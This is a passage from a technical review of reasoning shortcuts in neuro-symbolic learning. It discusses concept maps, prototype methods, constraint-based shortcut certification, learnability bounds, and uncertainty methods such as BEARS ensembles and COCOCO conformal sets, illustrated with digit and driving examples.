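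They consider another way to satisfy a rule without learning the concept. Suppose a digit classifier has labels for every digit except 6, and a rule says that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network could learn to recognise 6s from this rule. It could also satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, because the rule's condition would then never apply.

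For ordinary shortcuts, Takemura and Inoue use a task with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With only the digits 0 to 4 available, three ways of reading the digits satisfy all four sums. One is correct, another reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the third reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and Inoue report that their method significantly reduces shortcuts compared with earlier methods.

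They attribute this to the direct link between the network's outputs and the logical statements. But their rules specify the individual digits as well as the sums. The rule for a sum of 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second to be a 3, so a network that reads them as 3 and 2 breaks the rule even though its sum is right. Only the right map fits these rules, however the network is trained. In effect, the rules supply concept labels for every training example, so a fair comparison would have to give the other methods the same information.

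### One labelled image per concept

Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed by making fuller use of each one. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for a few labelled examples. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the more likely the image is to show that concept. If the only prototypes are for "3" and "5", and the squared distances to them are 1 and 4, the probability of "3" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 95 per cent.

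According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled prototype per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels do. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the images of each concept form a separate cluster, which lets a single label stand for the whole cluster.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search through the descriptions that the rule allows. If two digits add up to 10, there are nine possible pairs, from (1,9) to (9,1). The method draws candidates from a stored list, scores each by how close the images are to the prototypes, and trains the network towards an average weighted in favour of the higher-scoring candidates. If the images show a 3 and a 7, the pair (3,7) should score highest. The rule affects only which candidates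 are on the list, so each task doesn't need a new training objective.

With one labelled image per digit, the method read 96 per cent of digits correctly in the test with even and odd pairs. A similar search without prototypes read 27 per cent correctly. On Sudoku boards with four rows and four columns, where the only training answer was whether the board was valid, the figures were 99 and 32 per cent. The four digits are interchangeable under the rules of Sudoku, so a valid board stays valid if its digits are renamed in any of 24 ways. The search without prototypes therefore couldn't learn which digit is which from any number of boards, and it isn't surprising that it did little better than the 25 per cent expected from a random choice of names.

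Most of the improvement probably comes from the labelled images, not the new search, because the older prototype method was about as accurate with the same labels. However, the older method needed a specially designed objective and up to twice as much training time.

Handwritten digits also suit the assumption about clusters unusually well, because most 3s look alike. Pedestrians vary more. They include children, cyclists pushing their bikes and people half hidden by parked cars, and one labelled photograph may not be close to all of them. According to the overview, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevented all the shortcuts in tests on real driving scenes.

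## Checking a rule before training

The stop rule has only four situations, so one can count its 27 maps by hand. A rule with twenty concepts has too many maps for that, and a developer would want to know whether it allows shortcuts before paying for data and training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) turns this question into a problem that a computer can solve from the rule alone, without images or a network.

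### Naming the piles

Suppose a network has sorted images of the digits 0 to 3 into four piles, one per digit, and still has to give each pile a name. The concept map α gives the name of each pile. Every known answer is a constraint on α. In the paper's first example there are two:

α(0) + α(3) = 3  and  α(1) + α(2) = 3

Takemura and colleagues mostly consider one-to-one maps, in which no two piles share a name. Among the names, 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do 1 and 2. Either pair can go to the first equation, and the two names in each equation can be swapped, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 maps fit, seven of which are shortcuts.

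If someone names the pile of 1s, the second equation fixes the 2s, and two maps remain. Naming the 0s as well leaves only the right one. (The paper's introduction gives four maps after the first name, while its appendix gives two. Four would be correct if piles could share names.)

Takemura and colleagues trace such shortcuts to symmetries. For example, swapping the names 1 and 2 in the correct map leaves both sums right. One can therefore test constraints by swapping each pair of names in turn and checking that every swap breaks at least one constraint. The researchers call constraints that pass this test discriminative, and prove that the constraints of a task without shortcuts always pass.

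A task that passes the test can still have shortcuts. Their counterexample places the names 0, 1 and 2 on a circle, so that 0 follows 2. The constraints are that α(1) directly follows α(0), and α(2) directly follows α(1). The correct map satisfies both constraints, but so do the two maps that shift every name round the circle, by one step or by two. Exchanging two names reverses the direction of the circle and breaks a constraint, so the test finds no shortcut. Similarly, someone who knew that traffic lights go from green to amber to red and back to green, but not what the colours looked like, could rule out any exchange of two names and still have all three wrong.

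Shortcuts can survive even without any symmetry. For example, adding the constraint that α(0) is not 2 removes one of the three maps. Two solutions remain, which name the piles (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0), but no rearrangement of names preserves this set, because the step that turns the first into the second would turn the second into the excluded map. Takemura and colleagues leave open which easily checked conditions would guarantee a single solution, so for now someone has to search for any other solutions.

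### How hard the search can get

Takemura and colleagues prove three results about how hard this search is in the worst case. It may be much easier for a particular rule.

Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed shortcut satisfies the constraints, but proving that there are no shortcuts means showing that every map other than the intended one fails, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every task. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other of this kind, such as showing that no choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true.

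The proof converts any formula into a naming task that has one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. For example, "a or b" can be true in three ways, so its task has three shortcuts, while the task for a contradiction has none. A method that could quickly check whether any task has shortcuts could therefore quickly check whether any formula can be true, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

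Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true. The same conversion proves this because it preserves the number of solutions.

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Suppose a developer can get names in fixed packages, each of which settles the meaning of several concepts. No known method can always quickly find the smallest set of packages that removes every shortcut. Finding some repair is easy if names are available for all the concepts, because naming them all removes every shortcut.

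### The search in practice

Takemura and colleagues search using answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists the assignments that satisfy a set of rules. Their program first checks that the right map satisfies the constraints. It then forbids that map and looks for another. If the solver finds none, the task has a certificate.

They ran the program on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built for studying shortcuts:

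| Task | Names to assign | Shortcuts if names can be shared | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Four sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| 3D objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Abstract shapes (reduced from 18 names) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Real driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
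| Simulated driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Each search took about half a second or less, but the solver stopped once it had found 10,000 maps. The speed on the driving tasks is therefore weak evidence that the method scales, because finding shortcuts is easy when there are so many. Proving that there are none is harder, and the program did this for only two of the original tasks, with four and five names. Five names allow only 120 one-to-one maps, few enough to check by hand.

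Both certificates also depend on the ban on sharing names. For the four sums, a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, giving 2 and 4 the same name, and still get every answer right. Takemura and colleagues argue that the ban loses no generality when the question is whether a task has any shortcuts, but this example is a counterexample. Ordinary training doesn't stop a network from merging two digits, so the certificate holds only if something else prevents merging, such as a decoder that has to redraw the images.

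The constraints for each driving task came from eight invented scenes, although the real data set has 16,082 training images. Adding scenes can only remove maps, so a result of zero would also have held for the full data. The full data may leave no shortcuts even where the result was 10,000.

The repair program finds a shortcut, picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, fixes the meaning of that concept and searches again. With sharing allowed, three of the four digit and bit tasks needed one such fix, and the even-or-odd sums needed two. The real driving scenes needed fixes for all 21 concepts, and the abstract shapes needed them for all 8. For these two tasks, the repair amounted to naming every concept by hand, which would have worked without any rule.

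On the other two tasks, the program failed to finish within 100 steps. Each step fixes a concept that no earlier step has fixed, so 21 steps should always be enough for 21 concepts. The failures presumably come from how the tasks were encoded or from the program itself. Takemura and colleagues call the failure on simulated driving consistent with the hardness of minimal repair, but that hardness result is about finding the smallest repair.

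### Counting with rsbench

The benchmark's own tool, countrss, counts the maps instead of looking for one. It represents a map as a table of zeros and ones that shows which true value becomes which learned value. It then writes a logical formula that requires every training example to get the right answer. Each way of making the formula true is one map, so existing programs that count solutions to formulas can count the maps. For complex tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, whose estimate is close to the true number with high probability. Bortolotti and colleagues report that it works on every task in rsbench except the real driving scenes, which don't meet its assumptions.

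They demonstrate it on two rules for three bits:

| Training data | Are all three bits 1? | Is the number of 1s odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if the answer is yes, 336 if no | 192 |

The tool counts maps from true bits to learned bits, and one can reproduce its numbers by hand. Each of the three learned bits depends on a different true bit, which allows six pairings. A learned bit can copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 maps. When the data include every combination of bits, the first rule requires every learned bit to be a copy, which leaves one map per pairing, or six. Parity also allows any two of the three bits to be flipped, which leaves four maps per pairing, or 24. A single parity example rules out half of the 384. Bortolotti and colleagues call all these maps shortcuts, but each count includes the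 correct map.

The count of 24 is far smaller than the 65,536 maps for three-bit parity when a network reads all the bits together. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that each learned bit depends on one true bit. Marconato and colleagues note that without this assumption, the formula would be orders of magnitude too large for current solvers. The naming puzzle has a similar restriction. For the stop rule, there are four ways to give the names "red light" and "pedestrian" to the two things, and all four fit. The puzzle leaves out the other 23 maps, which include extractors that read a pedestrian differently depending on the traffic light.

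Even with this restriction, countrss has trouble with large tasks. Takemura and colleagues point out that it has to generate every combination of true concept values, which means 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, for the full version of the abstract shapes. They consider that infeasible, although Bortolotti and colleagues list the task among those the tool supports. Bortolotti and colleagues name larger tasks as future work.

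### From counting maps to bounding errors

The number of shortcuts doesn't determine how often a network's concepts will be wrong. Statistical learning theory approaches this problem by comparing the network's error on the answers (label risk) with its error on the concepts (concept risk), to find out whether a low label risk forces a low concept risk.

Marconato and colleagues present a general negative answer that Yang and others gave in 2024. It uses a quantity called knowledge complexity:

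KC = average, over the answers y in the data, of the number of descriptions that cannot lead to y

The stop rule has four descriptions. "Go" excludes three of them and "stop" excludes one, so if the two answers are equally common, KC is 2. The maximum is the number of descriptions minus one, here 3, and KC reaches it only if every answer leaves a single description. If KC is below the maximum and the extractor is unrestricted, the theorem guarantees that some extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk.

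The theorem still applies when KC is close to its maximum. For the sum of two digits, there are 100 descriptions, and if all are equally common, an answer is consistent with 6.7 of them on average. KC is then 93.3 out of a possible 99.

Learned concepts may still be useful when their risk is unbounded. The risk is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true description, so a single mistake with p = 0 makes it infinite. Suppose that one scene in a thousand shows a pedestrian and no red light, and that an extractor always calls this a red light with complete confidence but reads everything else correctly. Its concept risk is infinite, yet 99.9 per cent of its descriptions are right. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee, so getting one requires restricting the extractor.

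### Rules that expose a misreading

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, prove such a guarantee for tasks with k separate inputs, such as k images of digits. The same network reads each input by itself, and the inputs are independent draws from one source. The guarantee depends on what the rule does when all k inputs are the same. A rule β is k-unambiguous if

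β(c, c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

The sum of two digits passes, since doubling different digits gives different totals. Parity passes when the number of bits is odd. With three bits, for example, 0, 0, 0 has an even number of 1s and 1, 1, 1 has an odd number. Parity of two bits fails because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both have an even number of 1s.

Repeated inputs can expose a misreading. Suppose that 3s which the network reads as 4s make up a share p of all images. With probability p^k, all k inputs are such images. The network then computes β(4, …, 4) instead of β(3, …, 3), and k-unambiguity ensures that the answer is wrong. The misreading therefore causes wrong answers at least p^k of the time. Two-bit parity is not unambiguous in this way, so a network that flips every bit still gives correct answers.

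Ten digits allow 90 different confusions. Adding them up for k = 2, a concept error rate of ε forces an answer error rate of at least ε²/90. To be sure that fewer than 1 per cent of digits are wrong, one therefore needs a model that gives a wrong answer less than once in 900,000 cases. The corresponding number of training examples is

n ≥ C₀ × (L^(2k−2) / ε^k) × [d × ln(6Lkd) × ln(L^(2k−2) / ε^k) + ln(1/δ)]

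Here L is the number of values a concept can take, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the family of networks is. The theorem leaves the constant C₀ unspecified, so it does not give a number. But for digits with ε = 0.01, the first fraction alone is a million for two inputs and 100 trillion for four.

The theorem also assumes that the rule is known, that some network in the family gets every answer right, and that training finds a network that makes no mistakes on the training data.

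For sums, Wang and colleagues give a much better bound. It requires a second condition, 1-unambiguity, which holds when there is a position where changing the value always changes the answer. In a sum, reading a single 3 as a 4 changes the total, so the mistake shows whenever the network reads the other digits correctly. The number of examples required then grows roughly as 1/ε, regardless of the number of digits. Products don't meet the condition, because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are equal. Two-bit parity meets the second condition but not the first, so the second is not enough by itself.

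These results are consistent with the tests on even and odd pairs, where networks read digits separately and learned from sums but still mislabelled nearly all the digits. The digits in those tests were not independent, since an even digit never appeared with an odd one. If they had been, two 4s would sometimes have appeared together, and a network that read 4s as 5s would have answered 10 instead of 8.

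He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that repeated inputs are often impossible. A valid Sudoku row, for instance, never repeats a digit. They instead assume that the network already gives two images the same name exactly when they show the same concept. Under this assumption, a task is learnable if and only if the naming puzzle has a single solution. The number of examples needed grows only with ln(1/ε), because the images are already sorted by concept and only the correct names remain to be learned.

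If the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li bound the eventual concept error by the share of concepts on which the solutions disagree. In the example with two sums, the eight solutions disagree about all four digits, so the bound is 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Once someone has labelled the 1s, the solutions disagree only about the 0s and 3s, so at most half of the readings can be wrong if the four digits are equally common.

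### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about a rule, a list of concepts and a set of situations assumed to occur in the data, for extractors of a certain kind. It does not prove that a real street matches that description.

Suppose one network reads the traffic lights and another reads the road ahead, so that only the right map fits the stop rule. Suppose too that the drivers who supplied the training data also stopped for fallen trees. Trees are not on the list of concepts, so the model can get these images right only by reporting a red light or a pedestrian. Training will therefore push the second network to call a tree a pedestrian. The certificate is still mathematically valid, and running the check again would give the same result.

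The assumed situations can be wrong too, for instance if pedestrians in the data appear only at red lights. To check, someone has to label the concepts in at least a sample of the images, and avoiding such labels was a main reason for relying on the rule. Marconato and colleagues add that even a proven bound on concept risk applies only to data like those used in training, so it doesn't cover a combination of concepts that first appears after the car is on the road.

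## Extractors that report several possible meanings

When several concept maps fit a rule and the labels needed to single one out are too expensive, an extractor could at least report its uncertainty. A display that reads "red light or pedestrian" is less useful than one that reads "pedestrian", but it is better than a confident "red light" when the light is green. Ordinary training seldom produces such an extractor, and the most common designs can't represent that kind of uncertainty.

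### What a model learns from real streets

BDD-OIA contains about 22,500 frames from videos of real driving, each labeled with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "green light", "person" and "solid line on the left". The search for shortcuts hit its limit of 10,000 maps on this dataset. Six of the concepts determine whether the car may turn left. Three are reasons to turn and three are obstacles, and the car may turn if at least one reason and no obstacle is present. This rule allows a left turn in 7 of the 64 combinations and forbids it in the other 57, so by the counting theorem 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷, or about 10¹⁰⁶, maps fit the left-turn labels alone.

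In 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on these data. Their extractor didn't start from raw pixels. For each frame it received 2,048 numbers from a network that had already learned to detect objects in street scenes. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
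| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. The extractor could evidently have learned much better concepts from the same 2,048 numbers, but training on the actions did not favor them.

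Marconato and colleagues also compared the true and learned descriptions of whole scenes. For some actions, the extractor gave every training frame the same description, whichever concepts were actually present. They measured this merging, whereas the pedestrian mistaken for a red light is their illustration of a shortcut. Concept labels mostly eliminated the merging, except for left turns, where annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent in many frames and the models learned to do the same.

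### Mixtures of maps

Suppose one extractor reads a lone pedestrian as a red light and another reads it correctly. Both always stop the car. A third extractor that gives each reading a probability of one half also always stops it, because the probability of an answer is a sum over descriptions, and the average of two sums that equal 1 is 1. In general, if the maps α₁ and α₂ both fit the answers as well as possible, then so does

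λα₁ + (1 − λ)α₂

for any λ between 0 and 1. Marconato and colleagues prove this for predictors based on probabilistic logic. It can fail for Logic Tensor Networks. An even mixture of "red light only" and "pedestrian only" gives both concepts a degree of truth of 0.5, and the degree of "red light or pedestrian" is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Under the two assumptions behind the counting theorem, the converse also holds: every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optimal maps. An optimal extractor must give the right answer a probability of 1, so it can't give any probability to a description that leads to a different answer. In each situation, it can therefore divide its probability only among descriptions that the deterministic optimal maps already use.

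The weights in such a mixture are not unique. Suppose an extractor labels a lone red light "red light" 60 per cent of the time and "pedestrian" the rest, and labels a lone pedestrian "red light" 70 per cent of the time and "pedestrian" the rest. A mixture that gives a weight of 0.3 to the right map, 0.4 to the swap and 0.3 to the map that always reports a red light produces this behaviour. So does a mixture that gives no weight to the right map, 0.1 to the swap, 0.6 to the map that always reports a red light and 0.3 to the map that always reports a pedestrian. The extractor's output is therefore not enough to determine the right map's weight.

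If the factors don't determine the answer, a random extractor can be optimal without being a mixture of optimal maps. Suppose the rule requires the car to stop at a red light and allows it to stop or go at an amber one, and the model gives each of those two actions a probability of 0.5. The drivers in the data stop at amber lights three times out of four. An extractor that reads amber as amber predicts "stop" with a probability of 0.5, and one that reads amber as red predicts it with a probability of 1. Neither matches the data, but an even mixture of the two predicts 0.75, which matches exactly. The best-fitting extractor therefore reads an amber light as red half the time, and the correct concept isn't optimal.

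### Concepts predicted one by one

Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't output the mixtures that matter, because their extractors give each concept its own probability and treat the concepts as independent given the image. Take an image with a red light and no pedestrian, and suppose that "red light only" and "pedestrian only" should get equal probability. Both descriptions lead to "stop", so the car should always stop. But an extractor with independent concepts can only report 0.5 for each concept, which gives a probability of one quarter to each of four descriptions, including an empty road. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.75.

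Training therefore penalises this extractor for its doubt, by −ln 0.75 = 0.29 per image. If r is the probability of a red light and p that of a pedestrian, then

probability of "stop" = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)

and this equals 1 only if r = 1 or p = 1. The extractor has to be certain of at least one concept. It may stay unsure about the other, so r = 1 with p = 0.5 is allowed and means "a red light, and perhaps a pedestrian". It has no way to express "one or the other, but I can't tell which". Marconato and colleagues note the limitation in an appendix to the 2023 paper.

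In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), van Krieken and others criticise the assumption that concepts are independent. They prove that the usual training objectives push networks that make this assumption towards overconfidence, and that the best solutions often lie in separate regions, which makes training harder. For example, if exactly one of two concepts must hold, the only perfect settings of their probabilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every path between them passes through worse settings.

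Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires disagree in their 2025 reply, *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They argue that the tendency to settle on one solution comes from applying the methods improperly, not from assuming independence. Their argument concerns the cause of overconfidence in trained networks and does not affect the calculation for a single image. Assuming independence also does no harm when the doubts are unrelated, for instance if fog hides the traffic light and a van separately hides the pavement. It matters when the evidence leaves open which of two concepts explains the answer, as is typical with shortcuts.

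*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), by van Krieken and others, removes the restriction by filling in the description over several steps. Each step still predicts concepts independently of one another, but bases the predictions on the concepts already filled in. In the example, the model might first draw "red light" or "no red light" with equal probability. If it draws "no red light", the next step can make "pedestrian" certain, so the car always stops. Havasi and colleagues similarly predicted concepts one after another in bottleneck models. Van Krieken and others report strong calibration, including on a driving task.

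### An ensemble whose members disagree

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several ordinary extractors and average their outputs. Suppose one extractor labels every reason to stop as a red light and another labels every one as a pedestrian. Both always stop the car when there is a reason to, but both have the concepts wrong. Their average gives "red light only" and "pedestrian only" equal probability, and they still label green lights the same way. Each extractor can treat the concepts as independent, as long as one averages the probabilities of whole descriptions. Averaging each concept separately would give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, and treating them as independent would again put the probability of stopping at 0.75.

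The method trains the members in turn. Each new member maximises

(fit to the answers) + γ₁ × (distance from the ensemble's average) + γ₂ × (its own entropy)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new member's distribution over descriptions and the average that includes it. If two members are certain of different descriptions, the distance is ln 2, or 0.69, and if they agree it is 0. No concept labels are necessary.

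In the theory behind this, the goal is to maximize the entropy of the concepts given the factors, among all extractors that fit the answers. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble reaches this maximum, though it may need as many members as there are maps that fit. The stop rule has 27 such maps, but three are enough: one that maps every stop scene to "red light only", one to "pedestrian only" and one to "both". With equal weights, each description gets a probability of one third in every stop scene, which is the highest entropy possible for three descriptions.

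An extractor could meet the stated goal without ever showing a user any uncertainty. Entropy given the factors is an average over images, so the extractor could maximise it by giving a single description of each image with full confidence and choosing that description based on the colour of the pedestrian's coat. The practical method avoids this problem because its training objective compares the members on each image separately, which rewards uncertainty that a user can see.

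Marconato and colleagues measure success by calibration error. They group predictions by the model's confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average the gaps over all groups. If a model is 95 per cent confident in a group of predictions and 40 per cent of them are correct, the gap is 0.55. The table shows results for DeepProbLog. The digit task uses sums of the digits 0 to 4, and the researchers chose the sums so that shortcuts affect every digit except 0. The ordinary ensemble also averages several networks, but makes them differ without taking the rule into account.

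| Calibration error | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: concepts | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Digits: answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Digits in new combinations: concepts | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Digits in new combinations: answers | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| BDD-OIA: all concepts together | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| BDD-OIA: concepts for moving forward and stopping | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

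As the second row shows, the single model's confidence matches its accuracy almost perfectly on the answers but not on the digits, so users get no warning about the digits. BEARS roughly halves the gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits but slightly widens it on the familiar answers. On the driving scenes, BEARS greatly reduces the gap for each group of concepts but only modestly for all concepts together, where it is still 0.58.

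An extractor can have a low calibration error without good concepts. If it ignored the image and always predicted each digit with a probability equal to that digit's overall frequency, its error would be near zero. Maximizing entropy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The three-member ensemble for the stop rule gives a pedestrian a probability of two thirds in every stop scene. If only one stop scene in ten has a pedestrian, that probability is far too high, and the actions alone don't provide enough information to correct it.

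Disagreement within an ensemble is stronger evidence than agreement. If two members fit the answers equally well but assign different concepts to the same scene, the training data don't determine what the concepts mean. When members agree, the data may determine the meaning, or the ensemble may have missed the alternatives. Marconato and colleagues used five to ten members, but about 10¹⁰⁶ maps fit the left turns. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members, so an ensemble can cover few of these maps.

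### Sets with a guarantee

Calibration error is measured on test data, and neither ensembles nor diffusion models provide any guarantee about the next image. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) introduces COCOCO, a method that provides a limited guarantee. It outputs a set of possible values for each concept and guarantees how often the sets contain the true values. It works on models that are already trained.

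The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a general technique that uses labelled examples the model has not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of these for the concept "pedestrian". Each example's score is −ln p, where p is the probability the extractor gives to the true value, so the score is high when the extractor is badly wrong. The threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every value whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its true value's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set therefore contains the true value at least 90 per cent of the time.

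This argument does not require the extractor to be right. If the extractor labels many pedestrians as red lights with high confidence, many true values get very poor scores. The threshold then rises until the set for "pedestrian" contains both "yes" and "no", and the user can see that the unit is useless.

To cover a whole description of k concepts with error probability at most β, the method lets each concept fail with probability at most β/k. The chance that any of them fails is then at most β, whether or not the concepts are independent. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA and β = 0.1, each set may miss the true value with probability at most 1/210. With fewer than 209 labelled frames for a concept, its set must always contain both values. The labels for different concepts may come from different frames. Bortolotti and colleagues mention BDD-OIA as a case where computation becomes a bottleneck,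 since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations.

COCOCO then uses the rule to shrink the sets. Suppose that two images of digits get the sets {4, 6} and {7}, and that a separate set for their sum is {11, 12}. The method drops the pair (6, 7) because its sum, 13, is not in the set of sums. It also drops 12, which no remaining pair produces, leaving (4, 7) and 11. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such step is enough and that it removes nothing that is consistent with both sets.

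If the concept set misses the truth with probability at most β and the answer set with probability at most α, the revised sets each contain the truth with probability at least

1 − α − β

With both error rates at 10 per cent, the guarantee for the answers is 80 per cent, provided the rule connects the true concepts with the true answer in both directions. When it doesn't, the guarantee weakens by a calculable amount. In one set of photographs, dogs and horses have the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the rule recovers the right class only 80 per cent of the time. The guarantee then drops to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62 per cent, although the measured coverage was 89 per cent.

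Two further limits matter more for driving. First, the calibration images and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a guarantee calibrated in summer doesn't extend to winter. Second, the coverage is an average over all scenes. If one scene in a hundred shows a pedestrian without a red light, the sets could miss the pedestrian in every such scene and still contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.

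The clearest test for shortcuts used the sums of even and odd digit pairs, with no concept labels in training. DeepProbLog alone identified 13 per cent of the pairs correctly. An existing conformal method, which revises only the answers, gave sets containing all 100 possible pairs, so they always included the correct pair but ruled nothing out. COCOCO reduced the sets to about 12 pairs with 90 per cent coverage.

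The rule produced all of that reduction. The concept sets had excluded nothing, so the 12 pairs are those that add up to one of the sums in the answer set. Seven or nine pairs add up to each sum in this task, and the answer sets contained about 1.5 sums on average. Someone who knew the likely sums could have listed the same pairs without looking at the digits.

The sets become usable when the concepts are better. On chest X-rays, after training with concept labels, COCOCO gave an average of 2.9 possible descriptions, compared with 5.3 for the existing method, but coverage fell from 91 to 83 per cent. A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets and reports the expected coverage. With limits of five descriptions and two answers, the expected coverage was at least 77 per cent for descriptions and 82 per cent for answers. The measured coverage was 89 and 91 per cent, respectively.

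### What a user can do with the warning

The ambulance may pass a red light when nobody is on the road. With the faulty extractor, it drives towards the pedestrian. The three-member ensemble reports a two-thirds probability of a pedestrian at every red light, so a cautious ambulance always waits. Nobody gets hurt, but the emergency rule never applies, because the ensemble gives the same report for an empty crossing and an occupied one. No method of expressing doubt can fix this, because the training data didn't contain the distinction.

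The warning can, however, show where labels would help. Under the stop rule, an empty road has only one possible description, so labelling it adds nothing, while a model's uncertainty about stop scenes shows that those need labels. Marconato and colleagues tested this on images of simple coloured shapes, where the task is to decide whether an image follows the same pattern as two others. They started with ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 requests. With a single DeepProbLog model, it levelled off at around 75 per cent, no better than choosing objects at random, because the model assigned high confidence to its wrong concepts.

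Anyone who has concept labels therefore has to decide whether to use them to measure the doubt or remove it. In the test with even and odd pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues used labels for a fifth of the test images to calibrate their sets, and about 12 pairs remained possible for each input. On a test of the same kind, prototype methods such as that of Andolfi and Giunchiglia read nearly all the digits correctly after training with one labelled image per digit. These methods offer no guarantee for the next image, and they depend on images of the same digit looking much alike. But where a few labels can settle the meaning, it seems better to train with them first and calibrate afterwards.
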